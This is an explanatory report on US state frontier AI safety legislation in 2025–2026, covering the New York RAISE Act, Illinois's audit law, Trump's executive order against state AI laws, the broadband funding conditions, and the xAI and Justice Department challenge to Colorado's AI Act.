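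In New York, the governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments, in its next session. Governor Kathy Hochul did not receive the RAISE Act until December, almost six months after it passed, according to Berman and Oberfield (2025). Meanwhile, Andreessen Horowitz, an opponent of the bill, argued in September that bills like it were unconstitutional. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the final changes to technology companies' pressure for weaker duties and the sponsors' resistance to that pressure.

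Hochul opened negotiations with a complete rewrite of the bill that copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators accepted California's text as the base and won back a few stronger terms. The final deal kept the 72-hour reporting deadline and called for a state office to receive reports, but it dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. In her approval message, Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", which could have justified more precise wording but does not explain the lower fines.

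Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, eight days after Trump's executive order against state AI laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that the text she signed did not yet include the negotiated changes. Legislators introduced them on January 6, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and the legislature adopted them as S.8828.

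The two stages led law firms to give different starting dates. Alston & Bird gave March 19, 2026, 90 days after the signing. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) gave January 1, 2027, the date for the amended law. The table compares the amended law with the two California bills.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
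| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, if their revenue exceeds $500 million | Same as California |
| Central rule | Take reasonable care, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
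| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None required | None required |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Federal standard in place of state rules | No such option | For incident reporting | Accepted if equivalent |
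| In force | Never | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, a former computer engineer who had worked for the data company Palantir, sought the 2026 Democratic nomination for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where the party's nominee is almost certain to win. Leading the Future, the super PAC network that Andreessen Horowitz helps fund, made him its main target. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. According to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, the network spent roughly $8 million against Bores, and its other donors included OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Newsday (2026) attributed the campaign against him to anger at his AI legislation.

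Supporters of AI regulation spent even more. Public First Action, a group linked to Anthropic, spent about $11 million to help Bores, according to the West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*. Bores lost the June 23 primary to fellow assemblymember Micah Lasher, who led 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

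The result is little evidence of what voters thought of AI rules, because Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cautioned against reading the loss as a simple success for super PAC money, and noted that the attacks had made Bores nationally known. The attacks may still have served to deter other legislators. In his concession speech, Bores told supporters that powerful people had "decided they wanted to make me an example". A legislator in another state could conclude that sponsoring a frontier bill attracts $8 million in hostile advertising, even if it also brings $11 million in help.

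There is little sign that legislators drew that conclusion. The Illinois House passed a stronger frontier AI bill with no votes against it at the height of the New York campaign. Because the vote was so one-sided, however, those legislators did not have to fear standing alone. Any deterrent effect would be easier to see in a state where a bill depended on one determined sponsor.

The campaign moved the dispute over a state law into a federal election. Bores had left Albany to run for Congress, where he could have worked on national rules, and his opponents tried to keep him out. This fits the prediction that one side will follow the other into a new arena. The national pattern fits less well, since AI groups had spent on 35 elections by late June but the two camps had opposed each other only in Bores's, according to Fortune (2026). If each side had to respond wherever the other spent, they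 should have clashed more often. The prediction fits better if the arena is elections in general, because both sides had decided that they needed to spend on them.

The two sides have also spent similar amounts. Fortune reports that groups favoring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections by then, and groups favoring lighter regulation $22 million. Leading the Future, which favors lighter regulation, had raised over $100 million, so most of its money was still unspent. Some of the safety side's money also came from the AI industry, which makes it harder to describe the dispute as one between a movement and companies.

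### Illinois adds an audit

In April 2026 Illinois legislators were considering two bills on who should pay if a frontier model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have required companies to have a public safety plan but was considered very weak on liability by experts, according to Fortune (2026). The other bill, SB 3261, would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm and for serious harm to children. In late May the legislature instead passed a third bill, SB 315, which, like the California and New York laws, left liability rules unchanged.

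Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that the act closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's and New York's laws, and that all three accept an equivalent federal standard.

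The main addition in the Illinois law is an annual audit. From 2028, a year after most other provisions take effect, large developers must hire an independent third party to check whether they are complying with the law. The delay is meant to give auditors time to develop expertise, since few people have experience checking a frontier laboratory's safety work. Without an audit, a state would learn that a company had broken its own framework mainly from the company, a whistleblower or an accident. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains that SB 1047 contained an audit rule, but advocates failed to get one into either of the 2025 laws.

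OpenAI endorsed SB 315, including its audit provisions, after opposing SB 1047 and lobbying against SB 53. The change surprised the company's critics, including Nathan Calvin of Encode, who welcomed it, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026). OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, called the new approach "reverse federalism". With Congress deadlocked, the company would support similar laws in enough states to create a national standard in practice.

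The company also had a federal plan, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined in June. The plan would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal statute and then preempt state law. By supporting a state bill, the company could therefore help choose the text that Congress would copy.

OpenAI's turn to the states partly fits the prediction that a side blocked in one arena will look for another. It wanted a federal law, could not get one, and put more effort into state capitals. But it had been lobbying in Sacramento since 2024, and the bigger change was that it now supported bills there. Meanwhile, an OpenAI co-founder was helping to fund the attacks on the assemblymember who had sponsored New York's version of the same law. A company and its leaders may pursue different strategies, and neither fits entirely on one side of the dispute.

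California returned to outside checks in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets out how independent organizations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. The assessments are voluntary and neither law is limited to frontier models, but the laws could help supply the auditors that Illinois will require.

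### Three laws out of many

Three states, California, New York and Illinois, had enacted frontier safety laws by October 22, 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three had Democratic governors. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan (H.B. 4668) and Massachusetts, but neither had become law by that date. The Michigan bill had been pending since 2025, when the Carnegie Endowment ranked it among the three most significant bills of this type, along with SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

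Most state AI laws deal with subjects other than frontier safety, such as deepfakes, hiring software and chatbots that offer therapy. Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force in mid-2025, and the total has grown since. MultiState tracked 1,071 AI bills in the 2025 sessions and thousands a year later, but only a handful in each session concerned catastrophic risks from frontier models.

Almost none of the thousand state bills cited by supporters of preemption would affect how a laboratory tests its most powerful model. A federal law limited to frontier safety would therefore leave nearly all of the supposed patchwork of state rules in place. A law broad enough to remove the patchwork would override many rules that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

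Lawyers disagreed about whether even the three frontier laws formed a patchwork. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) described the Illinois statute as adding to a patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine thought the three states had effectively set a national standard. The second description is more accurate for the companies concerned, because a developer that reports incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency, and pays for an annual audit can probably meet the main requirements of all three laws with one compliance program. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so few large developers could afford to avoid them.

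### Preemption and the wording of the laws

The threat of preemption most clearly influenced the clauses that accept federal standards. While the Senate was still considering the moratorium, the working group published advice that California avoid a regulatory patchwork and keep "critical pathways for federal action" that offered comparable protection. SB 53's reporting clause follows this advice closely, and also addresses the complaint that companies would have to report the same incident twice. OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill, welcomed it after the signing as a path to "harmonization with the federal government", according to SiliconANGLE's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs landmark AI safety bill into law* (2025).

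It is less clear that preemption drove New York toward California's wording. Hochul signed soon after the executive order, and a near-copy of an existing law was easier to defend against the charge that each state was inventing its own rules. But technology companies had their own reasons to want the California version, which was cheaper to follow and carried smaller fines. Accounts of the negotiations emphasize that pressure, and a governor worried about her state's technology industry might have made the same changes without Trump's order. The order did not stop her from signing, even though Skadden warned that the Justice Department might challenge the law.

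The governors and sponsors described their laws both as a model for Congress and as pressure on it. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) called the law "a model for the nation to follow" and said it filled a gap left by the federal government. Newsom wrote in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) that California was "pressing the federal government to act on national standards". If Congress adopted standards at least as protective as SB 53, he wanted the legislature to align state law with them. In his 2024 veto message, he had defended California's right to act alone.

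Before signing the Illinois bill, Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but that many of them were captive to special interests, according to the Springfield Business Journal. Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote California's SB 813, said his state was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to do so, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

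OpenAI also wanted Congress to follow the states. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane 2026) praised the three laws for moving the country toward a common baseline. But those who want Congress to follow the states disagree about whether it should make their rules a floor or, as in OpenAI's plan, a ceiling. If Congress had adopted SB 53 as a ceiling in the autumn of 2025, Illinois could not have required audits the following summer.

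## The executive order against state AI laws, December 2025

While California and New York were finishing their laws, the White House looked for ways to discourage state regulation without waiting for Congress, starting with federal funding. On July 23, 2025, three weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium, it published the AI Action Plan, on which OpenAI and Google had given advice in March. The plan advised agencies with discretionary AI funding to consider a state's regulatory climate before making grants, and to give less if the state's rules might make the money less effective. The administration added that it did not want to interfere with prudent state laws, but it did not explain how to tell them from burdensome ones.

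The plan also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet networks, to examine whether state AI rules interfered with its work. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *What's Next for State AI Regulation*, read this as a sign that the administration might claim the FCC could preempt those rules. Neither request took money from a state or displaced a law, but stronger versions of both followed in December.

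### The defense bill and the leaked draft

Supporters of preemption tried again in Congress in November. Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes, as the Washington Legal Foundation recounts, and House Republican leaders sought to add preemption to the annual defense bill. Unlike the budget bill that had carried the moratorium, the defense bill needed the usual 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans had to win at least seven votes from the Democratic side.

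House Republicans had become more open to preempting state AI laws, according to IAPP, but senators from both parties opposed any measure that would limit those laws without federal rules to fall back on. Opponents of the moratorium had raised the same objection. In early December, negotiators left preemption out of the defense bill.

By then the White House had prepared an alternative. A draft executive order leaked on November 19, while House leaders were still working on the defense bill, and the White House reportedly put it on hold within days. The draft criticized SB 53 as burdensome and based on speculation about catastrophic risk. The order Trump signed on December 11 named only one state law, Colorado's AI Act, and said that any preemption bill the White House proposed would exclude some subjects, including child safety. IAPP also found that the final text gave agencies tighter instructions,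 though it left unclear how they would judge a state law.

### What Trump ordered

Executive Order 14365, published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gives separate tasks to two departments, two commissions and the president's advisers. An executive order cannot displace state law by itself, so each task relies on a power that the officials assigned to it already had.

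| Task | Deadline | Statute cited | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: form a task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | None | Formed January 9; entered its first case, against Colorado, in April |
| Commerce Department: publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | 47 U.S.C. 902(b) | No sign of a list |
| Commerce Department: make states on the list ineligible for some BEAD money | March 11, 2026 | 47 U.S.C. 1702(e)–(f) | Postponed |
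| All agencies: consider similar conditions on other discretionary grants | None | None | No known case of a state losing money |
| FCC: consider a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | None | Waiting for the list |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): explain when its law preempts state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | 15 U.S.C. 45 | Proposed July 1; no sign of a final version |
| White House advisers: recommend legislation | None | None | Framework published March 20 |

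### The task force and the list

The attorney general needed no new power to form the AI Litigation Task Force, because the Justice Department already represents the United States in court, but finding grounds to sue is harder. Trump instructed the task force to challenge state laws that are inconsistent with his policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework, but a judge cannot strike down a law for being inconsistent with a president's policy. The department has to show that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute or regulation. Congress has set no safety rules for frontier models, so there is little federal law for a state law like SB 53 to conflict with. Bullock expects the order's main constitutional argument, that states are regulating interstate commerce, to fail.

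Andy Jung of TechFreedom, one of the think tanks that asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, described further limits of litigation in June 2026 for the Washington Legal Foundation. A lawsuit can deal with only one law at a time and may take years. In Colorado, the Justice Department joined a case that xAI had already brought, and Jung expects the department to have more trouble when it sues alone. He has these doubts even though he supports federal preemption, which he wants Congress to enact.

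Commerce's list was supposed to help the task force choose targets. The order bases the list on the statute that sets out the duties of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of Commerce that advises the president on communications policy and runs BEAD. That statute probably gives the department enough authority to publish an opinion about state laws. But a listed law stays in force, so the list matters only if other officials act on it.

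Commerce had to identify, at a minimum, state laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The first description was aimed at Colorado. The second made frontier laws obvious candidates, because it could cover the disclosure duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A court would still have to decide whether those duties violate the First Amendment.

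The Commerce Department missed its deadline for listing onerous state AI laws. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that a White House official promised more progress in the following weeks and months, and noted that agencies had little time to devise new policies that would survive in court. Commerce still had not published the list in late June, and there was no sign of it at the end of November. Politics may have added to the delay, because a list would have forced the administration to say publicly whether it considered laws in Republican states, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, onerous too.

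### The broadband money

The order's BEAD provision resembles the condition that the Senate removed in July, but Trump acted without a vote of Congress and threatened to withhold far more money. Commerce had told states to favor the cheapest bids for building networks, which left roughly $21 billion unspent. States with laws on Commerce's list were to lose their share of this "non-deployment" money, which they had expected to spend on things like job training, telehealth and cybersecurity.

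The 2021 infrastructure law makes it hard to withhold broadband money from states over their AI laws. A formula determines how much each state can receive, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* explains, and a state gets its share once NTIA approves its plans. The administration can argue that the power to approve plans includes some control over how states spend their remaining funds, but refusing money because of a state's AI law would go well beyond that. The order seems to have been written with this problem in mind, since it tells Commerce to explain how differing state AI laws endanger broadband networks and limits the penalty to "the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The penalty would therefore have no effect if a court found that federal law did not allow it.

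Statements from the Commerce Department weakened the threat. In February 2026 Secretary Howard Lutnick assured a Senate committee that states would keep the leftover money, according to Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*, which found it unclear how the department would enforce the AI condition. In March NTIA postponed its guidance on eligibility, saying it needed time to review comments and hear from state broadband officials (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026).

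NTIA issued part of the guidance on September 3, letting states use some of the $21 billion to connect homes and businesses that the first round had missed. The guidance left non-deployment spending for later, according to StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds*. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reports that the agency first wants a better idea of what the new round will cost. The steps in that round could take up to 277 days, or until June 2027. One outside estimate put its cost at $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion that the AI condition could affect.

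No state is known to have lost BEAD money because of an AI law. Without a list or a rule, Commerce had no formal basis for treating states differently. All of them were still waiting on September 30, when senators pressed NTIA for an answer (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). The delay therefore hurt states without AI laws as much as it hurt California.

A BEAD condition unrelated to AI gives some idea of what could happen if Commerce acted. Dayen's *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (2026) describes a clause in California's $1.42 billion grant that would bar the state for 14 years from enforcing its own broadband rules, including net neutrality, against companies that receive the money. Advocacy groups urged California to refuse the grant. The state accepted it in early November, but told Commerce in a letter that the terms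 were vague and did not override state law. Neenan's *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (2026) reports that this argument did not persuade the administration.

California took the money even though it has the largest budget of any state and could have afforded to refuse, which suggests that a real AI condition would put most states under pressure. But California also disputed the terms instead of giving up its rules, so such a condition might lead to years of argument over what a state had agreed to.

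### The two commissions

The FCC's task mattered most for frontier safety laws. Trump asked it to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws, and reporting and disclosure are most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require. But the order names no statute authorizing the FCC to do this. The commission's powers come mainly from the Communications Act, and a company that trains an AI model is not obviously providing a communications service. Jenner & Block also notes that in 2016 an appeals court overturned the FCC's attempt to preempt two states' limits on city-owned broadband networks. That case differs in that it involved states' control over their own cities, but broadband is much closer to the FCC's usual work than AI is.

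The FCC had 90 days to open a proceeding once Commerce published its list. A year after Trump signed the order, Commerce had not published the list, so the 90 days had not begun.

The FTC got further, though almost four months late. On July 1, 2026, it voted 2 to 0 to seek public comment on a policy statement. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. The commission reasoned that consumers expect AI systems to be objective and accurate, so a company that secretly distorts its system's answers for ideological ends deceives them. A state law that forces a company to do this would therefore conflict with federal law and be "impliedly preempted" to that extent (FTC, 2026).

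This reasoning has a gap. As the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes the proposal, the offense is steering a system toward *undisclosed* objectives. Suppose a state requires a developer to correct a hiring program that wrongly marks down older applicants. If the developer tells its customers about the correction, it deceives no one and can obey both laws. The laws would conflict only if the state also required the developer to hide the correction, or if a court ruled that Section 5 forbids such corrections even when companies disclose them.

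The FTC's only named example, Colorado's AI Act, was also out of date. The FTC accused the act of coercing companies into changing their models' output, but Governor Polis had signed a replacement on May 14, seven weeks before the vote. Even if the FTC's theory were sound, it would hardly apply to the frontier laws, because requiring a developer to publish a safety plan does not make its model give false answers.

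The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged the FTC in a joint comment to withdraw the statement (EFF, 2026). It argued that the commission was exceeding its powers under Section 5 and could not preempt state AI laws that Congress had left in place. It also objected that the FTC would judge which AI answers are accurate enough, in violation of the First Amendment, and that a vague policy would let officials informally pressure developers. EPIC told the commission that it "does not have the authority to preempt state law", Broadband Breakfast reported. That objection is fair when applied to a policy statement, but too broad as a general claim because a valid federal regulation can preempt state law.

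### Legislation and the exempted subjects

Trump also asked two of his advisers to draft a recommendation for a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws. This part of the order is the safest legally, because the Constitution lets a president recommend legislation, but it also depends the most on Congress. The request led to the framework of March 2026.

In their recommendation, the advisers could not propose preempting state laws on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. They could exempt other subjects as well. The listed exemptions addressed some of the complaints that had defeated the moratorium, above all Blackburn's concern for children, but did not protect frontier safety laws.

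These exemptions limit only what the advisers could recommend to Congress. They do not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or Commerce from putting one on its list. The White House said it would not target state laws meant to prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), but the order's sections on lawsuits and funding do not include that assurance.

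### Objections and the administration's defense

EPIC's director, Alan Butler, called the order "exactly the opposite of what our country needs right now" the day after Trump signed it, and wrote three days later that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticized major news outlets for reporting that Trump had blocked states from passing AI laws, which he had no power to do. Both were right about the law, but the order's effect depended on whether states feared lawsuits and losing grants.

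State officials were worried at first, especially in California, which had enacted more AI rules since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Some later dismissed the threat. Mary Edly-Allen, the Democratic state senator who sponsored Illinois's frontier AI law, told the Associated Press: "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent."

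The administration argued in the order that 50 different sets of rules would be especially hard on startups, that some state laws force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate business beyond the state's borders. It said the country was in a race with its adversaries and needed the order until Congress set a national standard. House members supported this case in a letter to the Commerce Department, published by the office of Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and added that existing laws already protect consumers from many of AI's risks. Evans and Nick Langworthy, a New York Republican, also complained that the RAISE Act made New York a "de facto national regulator", according to S&P Global.

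The complaint about New York, a version of Thierer's "Sacramento Effect", is stronger than the complaint about a patchwork. The frontier laws closely resemble one another, so they are a poor example of 50 conflicting regimes. Some conservatives also doubted the wider claim that state AI laws form a patchwork. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, examined 276 AI-related state laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 in *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026) and questioned whether "patchwork" was the right word for them.

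### Whether the order followed defeat in Congress

The order seems to fit the blocked-arena prediction well. Congress rejected preemption in July and left it out of the defense bill in early December. Trump signed the order within days. Its BEAD provision revived an idea that had just failed in the Senate. Cruz, who had written the Senate version, stood beside Trump at the signing.

The leaked draft shows that officials had nearly finished the order by November 19, while House leaders were still trying to use the defense bill. Officials therefore cannot have written it because that attempt failed, but the failure may explain when Trump signed it. The White House reportedly held the draft back while negotiations continued and released the order soon after they failed.

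The July defeat is a more likely cause, because both the Action Plan's funding advice and the draft order came after it. The evidence is still mixed, since companies had asked the White House for preemption in March, before Congress had voted on anything, and the administration had been working on the Action Plan since January. Some of the legal case came from outside the government. Perault and Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz had argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), published three months before the order, that Congress's failure to act did not entitle the states to fill the gap.

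The administration also kept working through Congress. The order calls for a federal statute, and the White House sent Congress its framework three months later. The July defeat in Congress probably made executive action more attractive and affected its timing, but the White House used it alongside legislation and partly to put pressure on Congress. A state that feared lawsuits might ask its members of Congress for a settlement, and companies could cite the resulting uncertainty as another reason for a single federal law. The blocked-arena prediction explains why the White House turned to executive action after July better than it explains why the White House kept working through Congress.

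### Whether it deterred state legislators

The order led to no visible drop in the number of state AI bills. States had enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to S&P Global. By June 2026 legislators had introduced more AI bills than in 2025, and some of the sponsors were Republicans, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press. In December the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, also reported that state AI regulation had expanded during the year with bipartisan interest (Jones, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, 2026). The association has a reason to emphasize the growth of state rules, but its report is consistent with the other evidence.

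The frontier laws are a more direct test of whether the order deterred states. It did not stop Hochul from signing the RAISE Act or Illinois from passing a stricter law. But Illinois legislators voted after Commerce had missed its deadline, when the threat to their broadband money looked weaker than it had in December. The administration had done so little by then that their votes may not show how legislators would respond to a real penalty.

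State legislators wrote narrower bills in 2026, which the Associated Press described as a retreat from broad rules, such as those on bias in AI systems, toward more specific ones. It attributed the change to governors who had vetoed or otherwise stopped the earlier bills, some of them well before the December 2025 order. Colorado's replacement of its law during a federal lawsuit is better evidence of pressure from Washington, though Governor Polis had long wanted to be rid of the law.

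The White House may have had more influence through private conversations than through the order's formal provisions. Axios reported in April that the White House was intervening in Republican-led states to change AI bills it disliked, and described its calls to legislators as a "whack-a-mole" substitute for a federal policy. A Republican legislator has more reason than Edly-Allen to listen to a Republican White House. Any deterrent effect is therefore most likely in Republican states, in bills that sponsors weakened or never introduced, and would not show up in a national count of bills.

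## The federal challenge to Colorado's AI Act in court, 2026

The Justice Department first challenged a state AI law in court in April 2026, when it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act. The act was the only state law that Trump's December order had named. Colorado replaced the act five weeks after xAI sued, and by mid-November no judge had ruled on whether either version was constitutional.

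### What the act required

Colorado's legislature passed the act, SB 24-205, in 2024 to stop automated systems from discriminating against people in important decisions. It applied to "high-risk" AI systems, whatever their size or cost, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about a person's education, job, loan, housing, insurance or health care. xAI said in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that its general-purpose chatbot, Grok, would count as high-risk because employers could use it to screen résumés and mortgage brokers could use it to process documents.

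The act defined "algorithmic discrimination" as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. The definition therefore covered some unintended effects as well as deliberate bias. The act exempted the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

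Colorado's AI Act required developers of AI systems, and the businesses that use them (deployers), to take reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable discrimination. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) sets out their other duties. If a bank bought software to rank mortgage applications, the developer would have had to tell the bank, the public and the state attorney general how it evaluated and reduced the risk of discrimination. The bank would have needed a risk management policy and a yearly impact assessment, and it would have had to tell applicants that it was using the software. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with a penalty of $20,000 per violation.

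Colorado's AI Act was originally due to take effect in February 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Governor Polis called a special session in August 2025, partly to revise the act, but legislators agreed only to postpone its start until June 30, 2026.

### Two complaints

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court in Denver on April 9, 2026. Its main argument relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. xAI treated Grok's answers as its own speech and argued that the act would force it to change them to suit the state's views, particularly on racial justice. It also objected to the disclosure duties as compelled speech.

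The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows that Weiser did not oppose the request and that Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it the same day. The department's complaint was much narrower than xAI's:

| Constitutional ground | xAI | Justice Department |
|---|---|---|
| First Amendment | The act compels xAI to change Grok's output and to make disclosures | Not raised |
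| Dormant Commerce Clause | The act regulates work done outside Colorado whenever a system affects one Colorado resident, and its burdens exceed its benefits | Not raised |
| Due process | Key terms, such as "algorithmic discrimination", are too vague | Not raised |
| Equal Protection | The diversity exemption writes discrimination into law | The act both compels and authorizes discrimination |

Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) attributed the First Amendment argument to both plaintiffs, but only xAI made it. The Justice Department's announcement (2026) described only a claim under the Equal Protection Clause, which limits a state's power to treat people differently by race or sex.

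Suppose hiring software recommends 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants without using sex as a factor. The department argued that an employer facing liability for such a difference would adjust the software until the gap closed. When jobs are limited, it said, this means deliberately favoring some applicants because of their sex. It also argued that the diversity exemption let companies discriminate on purpose.

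The argument about compulsion is weakened by the act's wording. The act covered only "unlawful" differences in impact, so a statistical difference would not automatically have been a violation. An employer can also sometimes reduce a difference by dropping a factor that has little to do with the job. The exemption was more vulnerable because it openly favored one purpose, although it covered widening the pool of applicants and did not mention choosing among them. Barnes & Thornburg warned that the department's theory, if it succeeded, could also restrict other states' and federal agencies' rules on biased AI.

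### The agreement not to enforce the act

On the day the department joined the case, the parties asked the court to pause it because legislators might soon replace the act. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. xAI planned to seek a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continued, and Chung gave the company until 28 days after Weiser adopted final rules for carrying out the act to file the motion. His order also permanently barred the attorney general from investigating or penalizing any violation that occurred before the court ruled on that motion or within 14 days afterward, even if xAI lost.

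*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) described this as an agreement not to enforce the act against xAI, but the order does not limit the protection to xAI. It also covers any replacement that the legislature passed in the same session, so Weiser had agreed not to enforce a law that legislators had not yet introduced. He gave up little by agreeing to pause enforcement of the original act, which he had called "really problematic" the previous August.

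### Whether a court has tested the order's legal theory

Trump's order told the AI Litigation Task Force to argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or that existing federal rules preempt them. The Justice Department repeated the commerce argument in the January memo that created the Task Force. In Colorado the department used neither argument, and as Cooper and colleagues pointed out, its complaint did not mention the act's effects across state lines. The department's press release did not mention the Task Force, and Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* reports that the department did not immediately answer when asked whether the case was part of the Task Force's work. The order probably influenced the decision to intervene, because the department cited the order's policy in its complaint, but the lawsuit did not test either of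 the order's legal arguments.

The department may have chosen an Equal Protection claim for procedural reasons. A section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States a right to join an Equal Protection case if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. That section would not have helped the department join a dispute only about interstate commerce.

The choice of legal theory matters for frontier safety laws. A ruling that states may not regulate AI developers in other states could threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A ruling that Colorado had required or permitted racial preferences would threaten other rules against biased AI, but publishing a safety plan doesn't involve treating people differently by race or sex. The department relied on the second theory, so a victory would have left state legislatures free to pass most other kinds of AI law.

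The department came closer to a preemption argument in Minnesota, which had banned AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people. xAI challenged that law in July under the First Amendment. On August 18 the department filed a statement arguing that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The department took no position on whether the judge should block the law. On September 4 the judge refused to block it, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after enactment to sue. He did not discuss whether xAI's constitutional argument was likely to succeed, and the company appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

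### The replacement law

The Colorado House passed SB 26-189 by 57 votes to 6 on May 9, according to PPC Land (2026), and Polis signed it on May 14. The 2024 act never took effect.

The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026)) and the required impact assessments (Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026)). It keeps duties of transparency and documentation, and consumer rights, that apply when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)). The bank with the mortgage software would still be subject to the law but would no longer have to assess the software's impact each year.

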